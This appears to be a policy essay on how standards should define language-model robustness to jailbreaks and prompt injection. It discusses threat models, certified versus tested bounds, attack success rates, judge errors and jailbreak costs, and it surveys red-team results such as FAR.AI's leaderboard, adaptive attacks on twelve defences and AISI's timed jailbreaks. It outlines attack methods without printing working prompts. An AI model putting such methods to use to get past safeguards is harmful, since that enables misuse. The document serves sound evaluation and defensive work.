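# Tested or Proved: How Standards Should Define Robustness of Language Models to Adversarial Attacks

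## What it means for a language model to be robust

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and produces new text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies offer such models as chatbots, coding assistants and agents that act on a user's behalf. Developers don't want them to help with some tasks, such as making a nerve agent, but some people write inputs designed to get that help anyway. A model is *adversarially robust* to the extent that it keeps behaving as its developer intended when somebody crafts the input to make it misbehave.

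A standard that requires "adequate robustness" must define it. The definition could rest on testing, in which skilled people attack the model and it passes if they seldom succeed or if success takes enough effort. Or it could rest on proof, meaning a mathematical guarantee that no attack of a stated kind can work. Testing gives an upper bound on the model's actual robustness, and proof gives a lower bound.

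Language models read text as *tokens*, which are fragments from a fixed vocabulary, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that add 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, and some of its calculations assume a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. That allows about 10<sup>94</sup> different endings. Most of the difficulty in this subject arises because nobody can try them all.

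A *safeguard* is anything a developer adds to stop a model giving prohibited help. Developers train models to refuse, filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts, and limit who gets access. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* also includes the maintenance needed to keep these protections working as new attacks appear. Developers usually combine several safeguards so that if one fails, others can still block prohibited help.

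A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model past its safeguards, and a *universal jailbreak* is one reusable technique that works on most prohibited requests in a domain. Whether a jailbreak has worked is a matter of judgement. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), compares the model's answer with the original harmful request rather than the disguised version, because the disguise may look nothing like what the attacker wants. Chen and colleagues use a cruder method, which checks the answer for refusal phrases from a fixed list. A rambling answer without any of those phrases would count as a successful attack, even if it contained no useful information.

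In *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through a single channel, and compares it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in database software. The taxonomy calls this attack "indirect" prompt injection and also uses "prompt injection" for some attacks by the user. *Red-teaming* is the structured search for such flaws, often using an attacker's methods.

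### The threat model

A claim that a language model is robust means very little without a *threat model*, which is a statement of what attackers want, what they know, what they may change and what resources they have. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats a threat model as a requirement for scientific work on robustness. It argues that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could rewrite the model's internal numbers. Breaking a defence with methods its threat model excludes shows something about the defence's practical value, but doesn't refute what its designers claimed.

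Robustness depends heavily on what the attacker knows. A *white-box* attacker has full access to the model and its defences, while a *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and read the replies. Carlini and colleagues borrow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the defence works and should keep secret only what they can easily replace, such as a key that has leaked.

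Chen and colleagues show that measured robustness can depend heavily on whether an attack is tuned against the defense. They protected Llama-3-8B, a small open model, with a filter that rejects statistically improbable text, and attacked it with 50 harmful requests from a public test set. When they tuned the attack's added tokens against the model alone, the protected model refused all 50 requests. When they tuned the same kind of attack against the filter and model together, it refused none. Both figures are correct, but they measure robustness to different attacks, so a report that gave only "100% robust" or only "0% robust" would be of little use.

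The attacks a definition excludes deserve the same scrutiny. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot retrain the model or write the opening words of its answer. That assumption is reasonable for a service that allows neither, but it excludes attacks that are possible when anyone can download the model's weights.

### The worst case, the average and capability

Fix a list of harmful requests and a threat model. *Worst-case robustness* is the share of those requests for which no permitted attack succeeds. With $n$ requests and a set $A$ of permitted attacks,

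$$R = \frac{\text{number of requests on which every attack in } A \text{ fails}}{n}.$$

(Many models answer partly at random, so the threat model must also fix how many tries the attacker gets.)

A request counts toward robustness only if the model withstands every attack on it. Suppose one attack breaks 30% of the requests and another breaks a different 30%. The model's robustness is then at most 40%, although the success rate of either attack alone would suggest 70%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each request across all attacks instead of scoring each attack separately.

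This quantity differs from reliability, which concerns average performance. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. That failure rate is excellent for ordinary users, but an attacker searches for the failure deliberately, so its rarity matters only to the extent that it makes the search harder. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) similarly criticizes standard robustness scores because they average over a dataset and so reveal nothing about the samples that are easiest to attack.

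The literature uses the word "robustness" for several things. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) defines one robustness measure as the expected probability that a model's decision stays the same under small changes to its input. This is a sensible measure, but it is closer to stability than to worst-case robustness, since a model can be unaffected by nearly every small change and still have a jailbreak.

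A more capable model is not necessarily more robust. Carlini and colleagues call robustness "orthogonal to performance", referring to systems with superhuman accuracy that small, deliberate changes to the input could reduce to guessing. Capability can even make a language model less robust. Some jailbreaks that Vassilev and colleagues describe succeed because the model understands a form of input that its safety training never covered, and a more capable model understands more forms. However, the International AI Safety Report (2025) found that success rates for prompt injection were declining as training methods improved. Newer models may well be more robust than older ones, but one has to measure their robustness directly rather than infer it from exam scores.

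A model that refuses every request has perfect worst-case robustness but is useless, so evaluators should report any robustness figure alongside the model's performance on ordinary requests.

### Bounding robustness from both sides

With 10<sup>94</sup> possible endings to each request, nobody can compute $R$ by checking every attack. What people can do is attack, and prove.

A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on the targeted request, and no later discovery will change that. When an attack fails, the model may still not be robust on that request, because another attack might work. True robustness is therefore at most the share of requests that attackers have not broken, so that share is an *upper bound*.

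Proof works the other way round. A *certificate* for a request is a proof that every attack in the permitted set fails on it, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The certified requests all count towards $R$, perhaps along with others that nobody has managed to certify, so the certified share is a *lower bound*. Put together:

$$\text{certified share} \;\le\; \text{true robustness} \;\le\; 1 - \text{share broken}.$$

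The inequality holds only if the proof is correct, as Carlini and colleagues explicitly state, and both sides refer to the same model, requests, threat model and definition of success. As a check, no request should be both certified and broken. If an attacker finds a valid attack inside the certified set, the proof, its assumptions or the code contains a mistake.

Suppose evaluators test a model on 1,000 harmful requests. They prove the model robust on 300 and find successful attacks on 400. The other 300 have resisted every attack so far but remain unproven. Robustness is 30% if all of these can be broken and 60% if none can. It could be anywhere in that range, and the results give no reason to favor the midpoint.

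Stronger attacks lower the top of that range. If a new method breaks 120 of the undecided requests, the upper bound drops from 60% to 48%. The bound can move far without any change to the model, as Chen and colleagues found in another experiment on Llama-3-8B behind its text filter. An attack they tuned on the bare model succeeded on 8% of requests, so robustness was at most 92%. When they tuned it through the whole protected system, with the same limit on search steps, it succeeded on 88%, and the bound fell to 12%. With up to five times as many steps, it succeeded on 99.3%, and the bound fell below 1%. The 92% figure was correct as an upper bound but nearly worthless as a measure of robustness.

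Even a strong attack can leave the top of the range far too high. Some defences randomly scramble the input before it reaches the model or its filter. Against three of these defences, the same attack left Llama-3-8B refusing between 64% and 82% of requests. Chen and colleagues do not believe those numbers reflect real robustness. They think the randomness obstructs the attacker's search while many working attacks remain, which is why they also want a proof.

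Raising the bottom of the range takes more certificates: 60 more would lift it from 30% to 36%. Researchers can look for sharper proof methods, or developers can build a model or filter with provability in mind. There is also a cheap way, which is to permit fewer attacks. That raises the certified share while leaving the model exactly as safe as before, and a reader who skips the threat model will not notice. (Fixing the 400 broken requests is another matter again. It produces a new model, so the old certificates need checking and the old failures need retesting.)

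For current language models, a lower bound of 30% against a realistic attacker would be optimistic. Chen and colleagues certified a safety detector built on OpenAI's GPT-4o against changes to an average of about two tokens anywhere in the request. A detector built on Llama-3-8B reached an average of about six, but in a setting where the attacker could alter only what followed a fixed opening. The attacks in the same study were allowed 20 tokens. These certificates cover the detector's verdict, not what the model goes on to write. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that handle images as well as text, finds that end-to-end certification of generated text and instruction-following "remains challenging". Against an attacker who may rewrite the whole prompt, the proved share for a complete chatbot is probably close to zero. Its true robustness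 may be higher, but current methods can prove little about it.

A worst-case score records only whether any attack succeeds on each request, and *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) argues that this throws away information. A defence that removes all but one of the working attacks on every request still scores 0%, the same as no defence, though the attacker's job has become far harder. The paper proposes measuring how rare the successful changes are. I think the objection is right about security in practice, where searching for an attack takes time and computation, and Chen and colleagues concede that a near-zero white-box score does not make a defence useless. This is a reason to measure how much effort an attack takes as well as whether one exists.

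### Three questions for a standard

The threat model specifies which attacks a language model should be robust against. The AI Security Institute's procedure for evaluating safeguards begins with it. Developers state what their safeguards must prevent, and preferably also the kinds of attacker they have in mind and the assumptions they make.

Evidence of robustness can come from failed attacks, which give *empirical robustness*, or from proofs, which give *certified robustness*. The Institute's examples of evidence, which include red-teaming, are all empirical. It recommends that outsiders gather or review the results and that developers repeat the assessment as jailbreaks develop. The choice of evidence limits which attacks a standard can cover, because a proof needs a set of attacks that can be described exactly, such as "any change to at most two tokens". Nobody has an equally exact description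 of "any persuasive story", so a standard that requires proof will tend to have a narrower threat model.

The model with 300 certified requests and 400 broken ones passes on the certificates alone if the required robustness is 25%, and fails on the attacks alone if it is 70%. At 50%, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof for the 300 open requests. The model passes with 60% if requests count as robust until an attack breaks them, but fails with 30% if only certified requests count. Most of the dispute between tested and proved standards is about these open requests.

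Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a threshold for tolerable risk because it depends too much on the application. A percentage of requests is also an awkward unit for the threshold, since a recipe for a mild irritant counts the same as one for a nerve agent. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues use effort instead. Their hypothetical developer uses red-teaming to estimate how much work it takes to evade the safeguards, then enters that estimate into a quantitative model of how much the assistant adds to the risk of misuse. The safeguards are robust enough if evading them takes enough effort to keep that risk low.

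## Measuring robustness by attack success rates

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of requests, on which a given attack obtains prohibited help. To measure it, testers need a list of harmful requests, an attack to apply to them, a limit on the number of attempts, and a way to judge the answers. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe one such test from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses. The test uses 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are openly malicious. The rest are narrow technical requests that should be harmful no matter who asks, and two outside specialists reviewed each one. A model that only recognizes hostile wording might refuse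 the malicious requests but still answer the technical ones.

The judge is a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini. It counts an attack as successful only if the answer complies, addresses the original request, and contains at least half of a checklist of harmful details. This is much stricter than only checking the answer for refusal phrases, though nobody checked whether the instructions in the answers would work in practice.

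The judge makes mistakes. FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand and found that it had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If $s$ is the true success rate, then

$$\text{measured rate} = 0.764\,s + 0.023\,(1-s).$$

A true rate of 50% would come out as 39%, and a true rate of zero as 2.3%. Misses make weak models look more robust than they are, and false alarms could account for most of a strong model's score. The researchers balanced much of the sample between flagged and unflagged answers, so the error rates on an ordinary batch may differ. A reported success rate of 1% or 2% is not very informative unless the judge's false-alarm rate is well below that.

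### One model, several success rates

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports FAR.AI's test of that model in November 2026. Kimi complied 0.3% of the time when the testers made harmful requests directly, and up to 99.4% of the time when they added one short attack, using the same text for every request. A developer could truthfully publish only the lower figure, even though asking directly is the weakest attack available.

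The leaderboard has a less extreme example, which I find more worrying for anyone who writes standards. Timm and colleagues asked four models all 360 questions ten times each, with no attack, and counted a question as broken if any of the ten answers passed the judge. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each broke on one question, so they looked equally safe. When testers attacked the models, they found many reusable weaknesses in Gemini and none in GPT-5.6 Sol.

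Attack success rates also depend on the length of the conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models for Cisco with both single messages and longer exchanges, and the models ranked differently under the two methods. A requirement that "the attack success rate must be below 5%" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the attack.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is

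$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

At $p = 1\%$, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds about 63% of the time, and at least one of 300 about 95% of the time. So a 1% success rate gives little protection if an attacker can easily make hundreds of attempts and nobody stops them.

Gray Swan publishes rates of this kind in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It takes attacks for its own tests from the public red-teaming contests it runs. The table shows the tracker's mid-November 2026 results for three new models, as the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards. The last two columns show the results of applying the formula to the biological rate.

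| Model | Chemical | Biological | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 24 | 102 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 21 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 11 | 47 |

Success rates varied more between models in Gray Swan's latest contest, held from 16 to 27 November. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. By the formula, an attacker would need 231 attempts for an even chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra and 6 for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

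These conversions assume independence, but the contest's totals show that real attempts are far from independent. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of about 1,260 each, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. If successes had been random, anyone who sent a thousand messages would have been almost certain to succeed at least once. Yet only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Many of the others probably sent a few messages and left, which would explain part of this. But those who did succeed averaged 133 breaks each. One person's attempts aren't independent because people can keep reusing the same method, whether or not it works.

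An average success rate of 1% could mean that every request breaks one time in a hundred, or that one request in a hundred breaks every time and the others never do. After 100 attempts on each request, 63% would have broken in the first case but only 1% in the second. When the odds vary between requests, extrapolating from the average always overstates what blind repetition achieves. However, an attacker who learns from each refusal can exceed the extrapolated rate, and a developer who suspends suspicious accounts can stop the attempts early. Testers would do better to repeat the attempts and report the share of requests broken after 1, 10 and 100 tries than to extrapolate from a single try.

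### What zero successes show

If all $n$ attempts fail, the true success rate could still be above zero, but it's unlikely to be high. A rate of $p$ would produce $n$ straight failures with probability $(1-p)^n$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds roughly $-\ln(0.05)/n$. Since $-\ln(0.05)$ is about 3, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below $3/n$, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

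A thousand failed attacks with no successes would support a claim that the attack success rate is below 0.3%. To support a claim that it is below one in a million, testers would need three million failed attacks with no successes.

The rule requires the attempts to be independent random draws from the population the conclusion is about. If testers draw a thousand attacks from one family and all of them fail, the result tells them only about that family. Testers could have sent direct requests to Kimi K3.1 Pro for weeks without seeing any hint of an attack that works 99% of the time. Nobody knows how to draw a random sample from all possible attacks, so no number of failed attempts can show that attacks in general rarely work.

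### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and colleagues did define a population they could sample. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly by adapting ideas from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 support it in some way, 17 change its form, and 6 are follow-up messages. The blocks can be combined in more than 10<sup>8</sup> valid ways. They generated 1,000 of these combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

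Running all 1,500 attacks on 360 requests against four models would have taken over two million queries, so the attacks were screened in stages. In each domain, an attack first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests, then on at least 12 of 24 new ones. Attacks that passed both stages were tested on all 72 requests in the domain, and those that succeeded on at least 54 (75%) counted as universal jailbreaks.

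| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

These results are from June and July 2026, and developers have since released newer models. The differences are too large to be noise. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's, so someone with the expert's experience would hardly need to search for a universal attack.

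Biology was an exception, where neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and random search found none for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Timm and colleagues sent the biological requests without any attack, Grok's service blocked more than 80% of them before the model answered, and Gemini's blocked at least 97%. Neither service blocked any cyber requests at that stage. A separate filter probably accounts for much of the robustness in biology. If so, these developers already had a defence that they were not applying elsewhere.

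The judge probably makes the counts for the two weak models too low. If it misses 23.6% of real successes, an attack that works on 75% of requests would score only about 58% and fail to qualify. To score 75%, it would have to work on about 98% of requests.

For the two strong models, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of attacks in the sampled population that are universal jailbreaks by this test. But 0.3% of 10<sup>8</sup> is 300,000, so if the sample represents the whole space fairly, finding none in a thousand is compatible with hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failures are better evidence in one way, since the same choices worked so well elsewhere, but the rule doesn't apply to them because they are not a random sample.

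A more serious limitation is that the leaderboard excludes attacks that adapt to the target model by searching with its live responses as feedback. Timm and colleagues left them out because running such a search for every attack and request is expensive. They also note that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stall. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore come from a test that omits the attacks most likely to break them.

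### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 in the table by dividing the amount it spent on queries to the model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok 4.5, this implies that it spent roughly $3,700 in total. When the search finds no universal jailbreaks, the researchers can't divide by zero, so they calculate a lower bound on the cost.

They imagine an attacker who works through the candidate attacks in random order. The attacker tries each one on 8 requests and runs a full test of 103 requests only if at least half of the 8 succeed. (With 103 requests, an attack that works 85% of the time has an 80% chance of passing, while one that works only 75% of the time has a 5% chance.) The expected cost is then approximately

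$$\text{price per query} \times \text{queries per candidate} \times \frac{\text{candidates in the pool}}{\text{expected universal jailbreaks in the pool}} \times \text{redundancy}.$$

The redundancy factor corrects for near-duplicates. Ten working attacks that are all versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated ones, so the factor raises the estimated effort of finding an attack when the successful attacks share most of their building blocks.

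With no successes, the denominator would be zero, so the researchers replace it with 3. By the rule of three again, this is the largest expected number of successes that is still plausible after finding none. With a pool of 1,000, the attacker tries about 334 candidates on average. At 103 queries each, that makes about 34,400 queries, so FAR.AI's precise bound of $14,200 comes to about 41 cents per query.

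I doubt the bound is accurate to three significant figures. The report gives the same $14,200 for an attacker who screens candidates and for one who runs the full test on all of them. But if almost every candidate fails the screen, the screening attacker needs only about 8 queries per candidate, and at the same price the bound would be about $1,100. The published figure appears to leave out this saving. It is also the same for all four models in biology, although the method is supposed to use each model's own price.

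The bound is also an average, so Timm and colleagues go too far when they write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least this much if a universal jailbreak exists. If 3 in 1,000 candidates are universal jailbreaks, an attacker who draws them at random needs about 333 draws on average, but has a 10% chance of finding one within the first 36.

The ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts, since it stayed the same at every setting tested. Even my lower figure of $1,100 exceeds the same method's estimates for the weak models in the domains where they broke, which are $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

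Readers also need to know which cost a figure measures. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24, while the calculation above gives $206. The announcement also says the $58 attack works in every domain tested, which conflicts with the full report's finding of no universal jailbreak in biology. The $58 is the average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain.

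Cost has an advantage over a success rate because it can reflect how hard an attacker has to work. But a dollar figure changes when a company cuts its prices, even if the safeguards stay the same. FAR.AI's figures also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they exclude the cost of the expert's time. The number of queries is a steadier unit for attacks through a public service, and computing effort is steadier for attacks that optimize the input on the attacker's own hardware. Testers can report the success rate at several levels of computing effort, as Chen and colleagues did with search steps.

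Finally, finding a jailbreak can take much more effort than using it. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's study of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that once somebody shares a fixed attack, people with little skill can reuse it across many requests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an open-weight model, so its developer cannot patch the copies that people have already downloaded. Later attackers can therefore keep using a shared jailbreak on those copies with almost no effort.

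### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards* with the leaderboard. The standard requires that no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks can reliably obtain usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. According to FAR.AI, a model that fails the standard lacks state-of-the-art security, but one that passes may still be insecure.

The standard uses attacks that are cheap and mostly public, so people with modest resources can successfully attack a model that fails. Several developers already run defences that stop these attacks, which makes it hard for another developer to argue that the requirement is impractical. A pass shows much less than a failure, since the standard leaves out adaptive attacks, other kinds of harm, and any technique that isn't among the 67 building blocks.

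I think such a floor is still worth having. On the leaderboard, two of four leading developers were below it in July 2026, and a regulator could have found this out for a few thousand dollars per model in query costs.

Passing the standard will show less about a model's robustness over time unless someone maintains the tests. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public attacks before using them because they expected developers to have patched the exact wording already. A developer could likewise train a model on the 67 building blocks and pass without making the model much harder to attack by other means. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences develop. Keeping test items private, as Gray Swan does to stop them from entering training data, also helps.

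### Loss under attack

MLCommons, an association that develops benchmarks for the AI industry, measures how much safety a model loses when somebody attacks it. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define the *Resilience Gap* as

$$\text{safe rate without attack} - \text{safe rate under attack},$$

where the safe rate is the share of answers that don't violate the benchmark's rules. They took 1,200 prompts, sent them to 39 open-weight models, and then sent them again in the form of known jailbreaks. The average safe rate fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, a gap of about 20 percentage points. On a scale of five grades, 35 of the 39 models dropped by at least one.

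The gap between safe rates before and after the attacks separates weakness under attack from a general tendency to give harmful answers, while a plain success rate mixes the two. But the gap can mislead on its own. Prompts about sexual content had the smallest gap of all twelve categories, at 6.4 points. They also had the lowest safe rate both before the attacks (59.3%) and after them (52.9%), so the models had fewer safe answers to lose. A limit on the gap therefore only makes sense together with a minimum safe rate under attack.

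The score under attack is also an average over all the jailbreak techniques, whereas a real attacker would choose the one that works best. A model with Kimi's weakness could score quite well if the other techniques failed. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker needs to succeed only once, and say that their grades are not a risk assessment.

Another problem with the judge is that its errors may account for some of the 20-point gap. On a hand-labelled set of answers to attack prompts, it passed 17.1% of the unsafe answers and flagged 29.7% of the safe ones. If it had flagged safe answers to the original prompts just as often, no model could have averaged a measured safe rate much above 70% on them, but the average across all 39 models was 79.9%. So the judge probably makes fewer false alarms on the original prompts than on attacks. MLCommons later recommended checking the judge separately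 for each family of attacks, because it can do worse on some families than its overall error rate suggests. I would also check it separately on the original prompts.

### False refusals

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, and less extreme refusals can also produce a misleading score. A filter that rejects every message about chemistry would get a perfect score on chemical weapons attacks, but it would also block questions from students, pharmacists and people who want to know which cleaning products not to mix.

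The leaderboard cannot show whether a service also blocks harmless requests, since all of its requests are harmful. Claude Fable 5's service blocked 100% of them in every domain before the model answered, even without an attack. A very accurate filter could produce that result, but so could one that blocks far too much. To find out which it is, testers would have to send harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, such as a question from an engineer trying to fix a security flaw.

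An output filter that misses few unsafe answers can wrongly flag many safe ones, and one that flags few safe answers can miss many unsafe ones. Goel and colleagues compared five candidates for a judge of answers, which does much the same job as an output filter. One candidate missed only 11.4% of unsafe answers but wrongly flagged 75.9% of safe ones. Another wrongly flagged just 1.3% of safe answers but missed 84.8% of unsafe ones. A reader who saw only the lower error rate for either candidate would think it was excellent.

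Even a small rate of false refusals affects many people, because most users are harmless. Suppose one in 10,000 chemistry conversations is malicious and a filter blocks 1% of the others. The filter blocks about 100 legitimate conversations for every malicious one it encounters. A standard that limits the attack success rate should therefore also limit false refusals. It should require both measurements on the same version of the model with the same settings, or a developer could tighten the filter for the attack test and loosen it for the false-refusal test.

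## What counts as the strongest known attack

A standard could replace a fixed list of attacks with a requirement to withstand "the strongest known attack". That phrase does not specify who has to know the attack, what resources and access the attacker may have, or the date of the check. A literal reading also favours new defences, because nobody has had time to build attacks against them.

### Attacks built for one defence

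Researchers ran into this problem with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Small, deliberate changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and many papers proposed defences. The designers often reported success when existing attacks failed. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that several published defences had only hidden the signal that existing attacks followed, and that attacks designed to get around this still worked. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke a newer group of defences, even though the designers had already tried their own *adaptive attacks*, which are tuned against a particular defence.

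In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that people who defend language models have overlooked this lesson. Most test their defence on a fixed set of old jailbreaks, or run a general-purpose search that uses little computation and isn't adapted to the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 recent defences, choosing for each the method they thought most likely to work. Their methods included automated search, reinforcement learning (training an attacking model by rewarding it for success) and an online contest with more than 500 participants. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled an automated judge.

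The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The table shows what Nasr and colleagues achieved with automated attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted material | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective instruction found by automated search | 98% |
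| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on prompt injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
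| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The rates come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the defences. But the old attacks succeeded far less often than the new ones. A public collection of prompt injections succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, and against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. An evaluator who treated that collection as the strongest known attack would have passed all three defences.

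Nasr and colleagues used methods that were already public and needed no fundamentally new idea, but the attack on each defence did not exist until someone built it. A standard should therefore require a serious search for new attacks as well as tests with existing ones.

People were better at that search than software. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contest participants together succeeded every time. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting alone. The comparison slightly favors the people, because it sets the best efforts of several hundred of them against one program, but a popular chatbot also faces many attackers.

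The attacker's access and knowledge also affected the results. The automated attack on the filters used each filter's confidence score as feedback, which a commercial service could withhold. MELON relies partly on the attacker not knowing a hidden instruction. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker didn't know its design, and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence works, rather than how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs (the chips that run language models) can overcome in 24 hours doesn't offer the kind of security that cryptography does. Testing with this much computing power is a good way to refute a claim of robustness. But a regulator who required safeguards to withstand such attacks would learn little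 from the results, since nearly all of them, strong or weak, would fail.

### Safeguards that take longer to break

The study mostly attacked single defences. Large developers combine several and keep repairing them, and the evidence for these combined defences is more encouraging. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a result that Anthropic reported in January 2026. Red-teamers worked for over 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's newest defences without finding a universal jailbreak, though they did find narrower ones.

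The 1,700 hours are more informative than the 198,000 attempts. The two figures imply nearly two attempts a minute, so many attempts were probably small variations on earlier ones. One person works roughly 1,700 hours in a year, which is far more time than a curious teenager will spend, but a criminal group or a government could easily put in that much.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the same progress by timing its own experts. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. On the earlier model, a red-teamer needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse. The later model took over 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. Under a literal reading of "strongest known attack", the later model would have passed before the red-teamer found the new jailbreak and failed afterwards.

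AISI also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by then. These jailbreaks extracted prohibited information roughly as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given. This is consistent with AISI's other finding because that one concerns how long a jailbreak takes to find, not whether one exists.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI red-teamer Davies (2025) calls the time it takes to break a model's safeguards "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the testers' skill as well as the safeguards' strength. Davies expects attacks to keep getting more sophisticated, because his team has improved every time the defenders have. If so, seven hours with today's testers is a harder test than seven hours was two years ago, and rising times understate how much the defences have improved. The same trend means that a model whose safeguards do not change will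 become quicker to break.

The times also vary by subject. Davies reports that one model resisted for about five hours on biological misuse but only about ten minutes on other harmful requests. A developer who advertised "five hours" without naming the subject would mislead most readers.

In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which lowered the cost of attack again.

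### GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to the news site The Decoder, AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem stopped AISI from verifying the final version, so the six-hour figure applies only to the earlier safeguards.

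The tests of Claude Fable 5 are harder to summarise, and summaries of them conflict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, released on 9 June, reproduces AISI's account. Within a few hours, AISI's red-teamers had a jailbreak that obtained single answers to offensive cyber questions. After about two more days, they had extended it to longer tasks, and it sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps. They could not reliably get the model to complete a long attack, and were still trying when Anthropic released it.

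CNAS reports that AISI built the jailbreak within hours and extended it to agentic work within days. This is correct but omits the qualifier "sometimes" and the failure to complete long tasks. CNAS also puts the result directly after the six-hour figure for GPT-5.5. AISI had specifically warned against such comparisons because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to a new setting.

Anthropic's version errs in the other direction. On 12 June, when US export controls led the company to suspend the model, it wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which it defined as a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. AISI's summary doesn't use the word "universal", so the claim may well be true. But Anthropic added that it had not received even a narrower jailbreak that was concerning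 and "led to a harmful result". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's description of malicious actions by the model, unless the company meant that weaker models could have done the same.

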